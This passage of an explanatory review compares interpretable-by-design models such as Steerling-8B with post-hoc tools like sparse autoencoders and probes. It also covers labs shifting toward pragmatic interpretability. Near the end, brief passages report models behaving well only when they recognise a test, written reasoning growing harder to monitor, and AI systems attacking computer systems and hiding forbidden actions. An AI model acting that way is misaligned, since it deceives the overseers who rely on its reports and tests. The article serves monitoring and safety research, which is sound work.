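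None of this isolates the effect of the concept layer. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model, scored ten points higher, but it was trained on different text with more compute. Steerling-8B also had problems unrelated to its concepts. Heavy masking late in pretraining lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, before mid-training restored it. A fair comparison would need a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text and schedules without a concept layer. Guide Labs did not train one. Pretraining Steerling-8B took three weeks on 320 graphics processors, and a second model would have roughly doubled the computing required.

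After instruction tuning, the gap was larger. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six tests, while five other instruction-tuned models ranged from 27.9 to 55.4, with a mean of 45.4. Here too, the models differ in so many ways that the gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making the middle layers clear.

### Tests and criticism from outside Guide Labs

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the named concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The exact sum answers part of this objection, because every active concept changes the output scores unless its direction is at right angles to the weights. But a named concept's effect may be small compared with those of the unknown concepts, and the transformer may have determined the decision before the concept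 layer, in which case the concept would reflect the decision without having influenced it.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing the concepts could correct mistakes that matter. They gave the early 2026 release of Steerling-8B 400 medical cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real patient messages. Of the 144 cases that needed urgent attention, Steerling-8B recognised 51 and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, recognised 65. The Qwen version they used had been tuned to follow instructions, which gave it an advantage because the task was posed as an instruction.

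They then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of emergency, using the cases the physician had written:

| Change to Steerling-8B | Missed emergencies corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off 20 emergency-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off 20 random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Setting the relevant concepts to high values, near the top of their range in correctly detected emergencies, had almost the same effect as switching them off. The high values corrected 19 missed emergencies and lost 24 correct detections. If the concepts worked as their names suggest, the two changes should have had opposite effects. Both changes lost more correct detections than they gained, and the difference between switching off relevant and random concepts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.84). Some answers may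 have changed because the model's output is partly random.

Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 2,700 are, so the library may have had few good matches for some of the emergencies. Another possible explanation is the layer's position. Changing a concept there makes related words more or less likely, but the transformer has already processed the current token. An edit can therefore make words about heart attacks more likely, but it can influence the model's judgement of whether a patient is having one only indirectly, through the words the model writes and then takes as input.

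## Explaining a trained network instead

Guide Labs had to train a model from scratch to get one readable layer. The alternative is to explain a network that is already trained, which Zhang and Zhu called the easier task in 2018. That year, they and their colleagues tried this on the same networks and animal pictures they had used for the interpretable CNN, so their results allow a direct comparison of the two approaches.

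### A second network that translates the first

*Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* reports that separating a middle layer into object parts sometimes lowers classification performance, so people usually have to trade a clear middle layer against accuracy. The paper changes approach to avoid this, using two networks. The performer is an ordinary trained classifier, which stays frozen. The explainer is a new network that translates the performer's features from one late layer into features that each stand for one object part. The performer doesn't use the translation, so its accuracy cannot change.

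The explainer has two tracks. The part track has two layers of filters, trained with the interpretable CNN's filter loss and followed by its mask. The ordinary track is a plain convolutional layer for everything else, such as textures, which the part filters might otherwise pass off as parts. The explainer adds the two tracks together:

features = p × parts + (1 − p) × rest

It learns the number p, between 0 and 1. It also rescales every channel to the same average strength, so p = 0.9 means nine tenths of the signal comes from the part track. Two more layers then predict the activations of the performer's next two layers.

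Training minimises three terms: the error of this reconstruction, the filter loss and a penalty of −log p. The penalty raises p, but the reconstruction error lowers it again if the parts alone cannot reproduce the performer's activations. Training needs no labels for the pictures or their parts.

The new filters were much clearer than the performer's own. With VGG-16, location instability fell from 0.139 to 0.090 on the Pascal VOC animals and from 0.137 to 0.049 on birds. In the three VGG networks, p was between 0.81 and 0.96, but for AlexNet on birds it was only 0.58. A 2019 summary of the work concludes that parts explain about 90% of the performer's signals. That claim is too strong, because p measures the strength of activations, not the information in them, and training rewards a high p regardless of what the performer contains.

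### What the translation leaves out

The researchers tested how complete the translation was by feeding the rebuilt features back into the performer and using them for classification. The table compares the resulting error rates, in per cent, with those of the interpretable CNN on the task of telling one kind of animal from everything else.

| Network | Animals: original | Animals: rebuilt | Animals: interpretable CNN | Birds: original | Birds: rebuilt | Birds: interpretable CNN |
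|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| VGG-M | 3.2 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| VGG-S | 2.3 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| VGG-16 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The rebuilt features caused more errors than the interpretable CNN in all eight comparisons, so training a network to be readable preserved more accuracy than translating an ordinary network into readable features. However, the interpretable CNN's errors affect anyone who uses it, while the explainer's errors only measure how much the explanation misses and don't affect users of the performer.

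The gap was much smaller for networks that recognised all six Pascal VOC animals. Rebuilding the features raised the error from 6.1% to 6.6% for VGG-M, from 6.0% to 7.0% for VGG-S and from 2.0% to 2.2% for VGG-16.

The researchers also trained a version of the explainer to classify the pictures instead of reproducing the performer's features. With VGG-16, its error on single animals was 1.8% for Pascal VOC and 0.9% for birds, close to the performer's. Part features with an ordinary track beside them can therefore hold enough information to classify well. But the researchers did not count this version as an explanation, because it learned from the labels and not from the performer. It is better described as another network trained to be readable, with the ordinary track as its residual channel.

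### How a sparse autoencoder works

The explainer looks for object parts, which limits it to pictures of objects. A sparse autoencoder assumes only that each activation is a sum of a few features from a long list, and it has become a standard tool for language models.

Let x be the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number per feature, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by the feature's number and adds up the results:

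x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Over a large body of text, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder uses a feature only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving each z and doubling each direction.

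The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose a single feature is present with strength 4, and λ is 1. The autoencoder then minimises (4 − z)² + z, which gives z = 3.5. In general it subtracts λ/2 from the true strength, and it misses features weaker than λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature.

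The dictionaries are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 features for every number in the layer. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that gives 73,728 features, and they allowed an average of 80 to 320 to be active on each token. Nobody has to label the text, but the features must be described afterwards, usually by a language model.

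A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds, but not how the model computed it. Barez and colleagues recommend a related tool, the transcoder, for feed-forward layers. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input through a few active features, so each feature describes part of the computation.

### The cost of using the reconstruction

Fitting an autoencoder does not change the original model, so the model loses no accuracy. To find out how much the features miss, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts text.

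The best-known figure comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao of OpenAI and colleagues. They fitted a top-k autoencoder with 16 million features to one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. On the simple power law that Madsen and colleagues fitted to much smaller models, this corresponds to a loss about 15% higher. The gap for GPT-4 was probably smaller, because a larger model's loss is closer to the lowest achievable value.

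A factor of ten is far less than the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers. But those transformers are sparse throughout, while this autoencoder replaced only one layer. Errors could build up if autoencoders replaced every layer.

More recent work often reports explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, a JumpReLU autoencoder with about 160 active features explained 85% of the variance at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. This percentage cannot be converted into compute, because the missing 15% could be noise or something the model's performance depends on.

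Researchers can keep the difference between x and x̂ and add it back, which restores the model's exact behaviour. This difference plays the same role as the remainder in Steerling-8B and is just as unreadable.

### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

A good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the features the model uses, because more than one dictionary can produce it. The training objective rewards short descriptions, and the shortest description may use different features.

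Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An autoencoder can describe a red triangle with both features, for an activity penalty of 2λ. It can also learn a separate "red triangle" feature that points halfway between the two. That feature needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is equally exact. If red triangles are common, the lower penalty justifies including the separate feature in the dictionary. The "red" feature is then inactive on red triangles, so anyone using it to find red things will miss them.

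Researchers call this feature absorption. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because a feature for that specific word activates instead. They also describe the opposite problem, in which several features represent the same concept, and report that 10% to 50% of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder never activate.

The dictionary also depends on chance. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features match, although frequent features with clear meanings tend to appear both times. Locatello and colleagues found a similar effect in β-VAEs, where the random start affected disentanglement about as much as the choice of method. Barez and colleagues advise treating the features as one valid approximate description, not as the model's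 true features.

### Trained features against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues tested how many true features autoencoders recover by building artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding up about 20 of them on average. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

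When all the features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found three of the 3,200.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features appeared in about three examples per million and the most common in about 6%. The top-k autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. This is a serious weakness if Elhage and colleagues are right that superposition mainly affects rare features.

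For real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they deliberately restricted. One kind had fixed random directions. Another had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. The third kind started with random directions and could adjust them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B.

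| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

A fourth test, like the one for MoE-X, measured how accurately descriptions of the features predicted which passages would activate them. Accuracy was 90% for the trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near random. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%.

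The result for detecting concepts is the most damaging. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of what the autoencoder learned.

The other results are less damaging than a claim that "random features do just as well" would suggest, because the autoencoder that matched the trained one was only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, and two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore still add a great deal of structure. The autoencoders with fully random directions or encoders did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

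Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* provides similar evidence from autoencoders fitted to language models with random weights. In many settings, their features scored about as well on descriptions and reconstruction as those from trained models. A random transformer has learned nothing, so those scores can't show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

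### Disappointing results on practical tasks

If standard scores prove little, usefulness might be a better test. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. The group said that probes are very effective and need little compute, and it gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

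Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and spotting poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had repeatedly been misled by promising results until they looked hard for a strong alternative.

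These studies are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against explaining trained networks in general, because probes are also applied after training. They also test autoencoders where probes are strongest, on concepts that researchers already know to look for and have labelled examples of. Autoencoders were meant to reveal concepts that nobody had thought of, and accuracy on a known concept doesn't measure how well they do that. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks.

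Evidence is divided on how well autoencoders work for steering. On the AxBench benchmark, even simple methods outperformed autoencoders. A later paper responded that autoencoders can outperform the simple methods.

In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted its overall strategy away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, choose those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measure progress by experiment.

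### Does an explanation need a model trained for it?

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that such disappointments have a common cause. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing makes a model's representations divide into meaningful units. A post-hoc method has to assume that this structure exists, so it may work but isn't guaranteed to.

They set out five conditions for an explanation that people can rely on:

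- The features belong to the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation predicts what will happen when someone changes a feature. If it credits a feature with 1.2 points of a word's score, removing the feature should lower the score by about 1.2.
- The change is of a kind that the model met in training.
- The name or description of each feature is accurate.
- The named features account for most of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

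Training helps most clearly with the third condition. To measure how much a word in the prompt matters, researchers often replace it with zeros or a random token. An ordinary model may never have been trained on such an input, so the change in its output may have little to do with the word. Steerling-8B's masks avoid this problem.

The advantage is smaller for concepts. If a researcher fits a sparse autoencoder to the final hidden state of an ordinary model and keeps the error as a remainder, each word's score splits into one term per feature, exactly as in Steerling-8B. Building in a concept layer adds names chosen in advance and, in Steerling-8B's case, some training in responding to edited concepts. It does not guarantee that the names are right or that the edits work. Basu and colleagues found that editing Steerling-8B's emergency-related concepts worked no better than editing random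 ones.

Madsen and colleagues also point out that two models with the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations, a version of the Rashomon effect. They solve this by fixing the list of concepts before training, so that all models trained this way are explained in the same terms and are easier to compare. But someone investigating a particular model needs to know how that model works, and if two models work differently, their explanations should differ.

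Post-hoc explanations come with no guarantee, so they should be tested rather than dismissed. Barez and colleagues suggest three checks for a feature. Switching it off should remove the concept it is thought to represent from the model's answers, switching on that feature alone should produce the concept, and neither change should affect unrelated concepts. The same checks apply to models trained to be readable.

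### Useful results without a complete explanation

Some of the strongest replies to the critics use tools simpler than autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the individual feed-forward neurons of open language models, without extra training or labelled examples. They chose neurons based on what activates each one and what it adds to the model's output.

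These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in deliberately altered models. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and tests of the model's answers alone could easily miss this.

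According to a companion article, neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to a model's internal state at the same moment. If so, ordinary networks may be clearer than researchers assumed when they searched for dictionaries. A neuron could still be polysemantic, with different meanings in different texts.

Other tools translate a model's internal state into words. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes at a middle layer affect the model's output, averages these effects over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to convert an activation into the words it makes more likely. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a separate conversion to each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more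 reliably than the original. They call the work preliminary.

A clear translation of a model's activations can still add little to what the model writes openly. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which AI agents predicted how a model would behave if its circumstances changed. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only transcripts. Another study found that standard tests of such tools can be solved without looking inside the model.

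There is more reason to examine a model's internals when its written reasoning leaves out something important. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by DeepMind's Neel Nanda, opens with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the result does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere, and its written reasoning may not mention the test.

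### Anthropic moves away from full explanation

Anthropic's researchers had done more than most to pursue a complete account of trained networks, from toy models of superposition to the first large sparse autoencoders. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

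One reason to explain a trained network instead is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text see less of how it reached an answer. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were representing internally at the time.

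The other reason is that researchers have found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and easier to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors that run on its models in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

The change of plan shows that two leading groups, both with access to frontier models, no longer expect full explanation to be the quickest way to make those models safer. A full explanation may still be possible, since a team with urgent problems might postpone a project that would eventually succeed.

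### Easier to start, but not clearly easier to finish

The two routes differ in what they need at the outset and in how far anyone has taken them.

| | Training for clarity | Explaining a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A new training run; weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more than ordinary ones | About 12 hours on one processor for an autoencoder at one layer of Gemma-2-2B |
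| Labels | None for sparse networks; over a trillion labelled tokens for Steerling-8B | None for an autoencoder, but its features need names; labelled examples for a probe |
| Coverage | The top layers of the interpretable CNN, the last layer of Steerling-8B, or all layers of a small weight-sparse model | Any layer, with an unexplained remainder |
| Faithfulness | Some properties hold by design, but the meanings of units need testing | Both the features and their meanings need testing |
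| Frontier models | Steerling-8B, far below the frontier, is the largest model described here | In use at Anthropic |

Explaining a trained network clearly takes less compute to start. At the rate Korznikov and colleagues report, training an autoencoder for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would take about 310 processor-hours. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 160,000. The models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but a small research group has enough compute to train the autoencoders and not enough to pretrain Steerling-8B. Ready-made autoencoders for the Gemma and Llama models are also free to download.

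The comparison is different for a company that is about to train a model anyway, because it only has to count what clarity adds to the run. For Steerling-8B, that was about 5% more computation for the labelling and the concept layer, plus whatever capability the model lost. The company would also need to build the labelling system and decide before training which concepts matter, whereas it could fit an autoencoder later, when someone has a new question.

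It is much less clear which route is easier to finish. A finished explanation would cover every layer and correctly predict what happens when someone changes any part of the network. Nobody is close to this for ordinary language models. Autoencoders leave some of the network's activity unexplained, miss rare features and can learn different features from different random starts. There is also no accepted test for when a dictionary is complete.

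Training for clarity has come closer to a complete explanation, but only in small networks. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted a weight-sparse transformer's mistakes from their account of how it counts brackets, but most individual weights in such models still lack a short explanation. Zhang and Zhu were right about the effort needed to begin, but their judgement does not extend to a complete explanation. On present evidence, a sparse network is easier to understand than an ordinary one, although it is harder to obtain.

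Some researchers now combine the two routes, as Gao and colleagues did when they built bridges between sparse and dense models. Barez and colleagues start with a trained language model and a fixed sparse autoencoder, then train the model further so that its activations really are sums of a few dictionary features. This largely preserves the model's performance. A 2026 version trains the model and autoencoder together and keeps the feature directions nearly perpendicular, so that the dictionary can describe each activation in only one way. This removes some of the ambiguity of applying an autoencoder to an unchanged model, but the model's accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.
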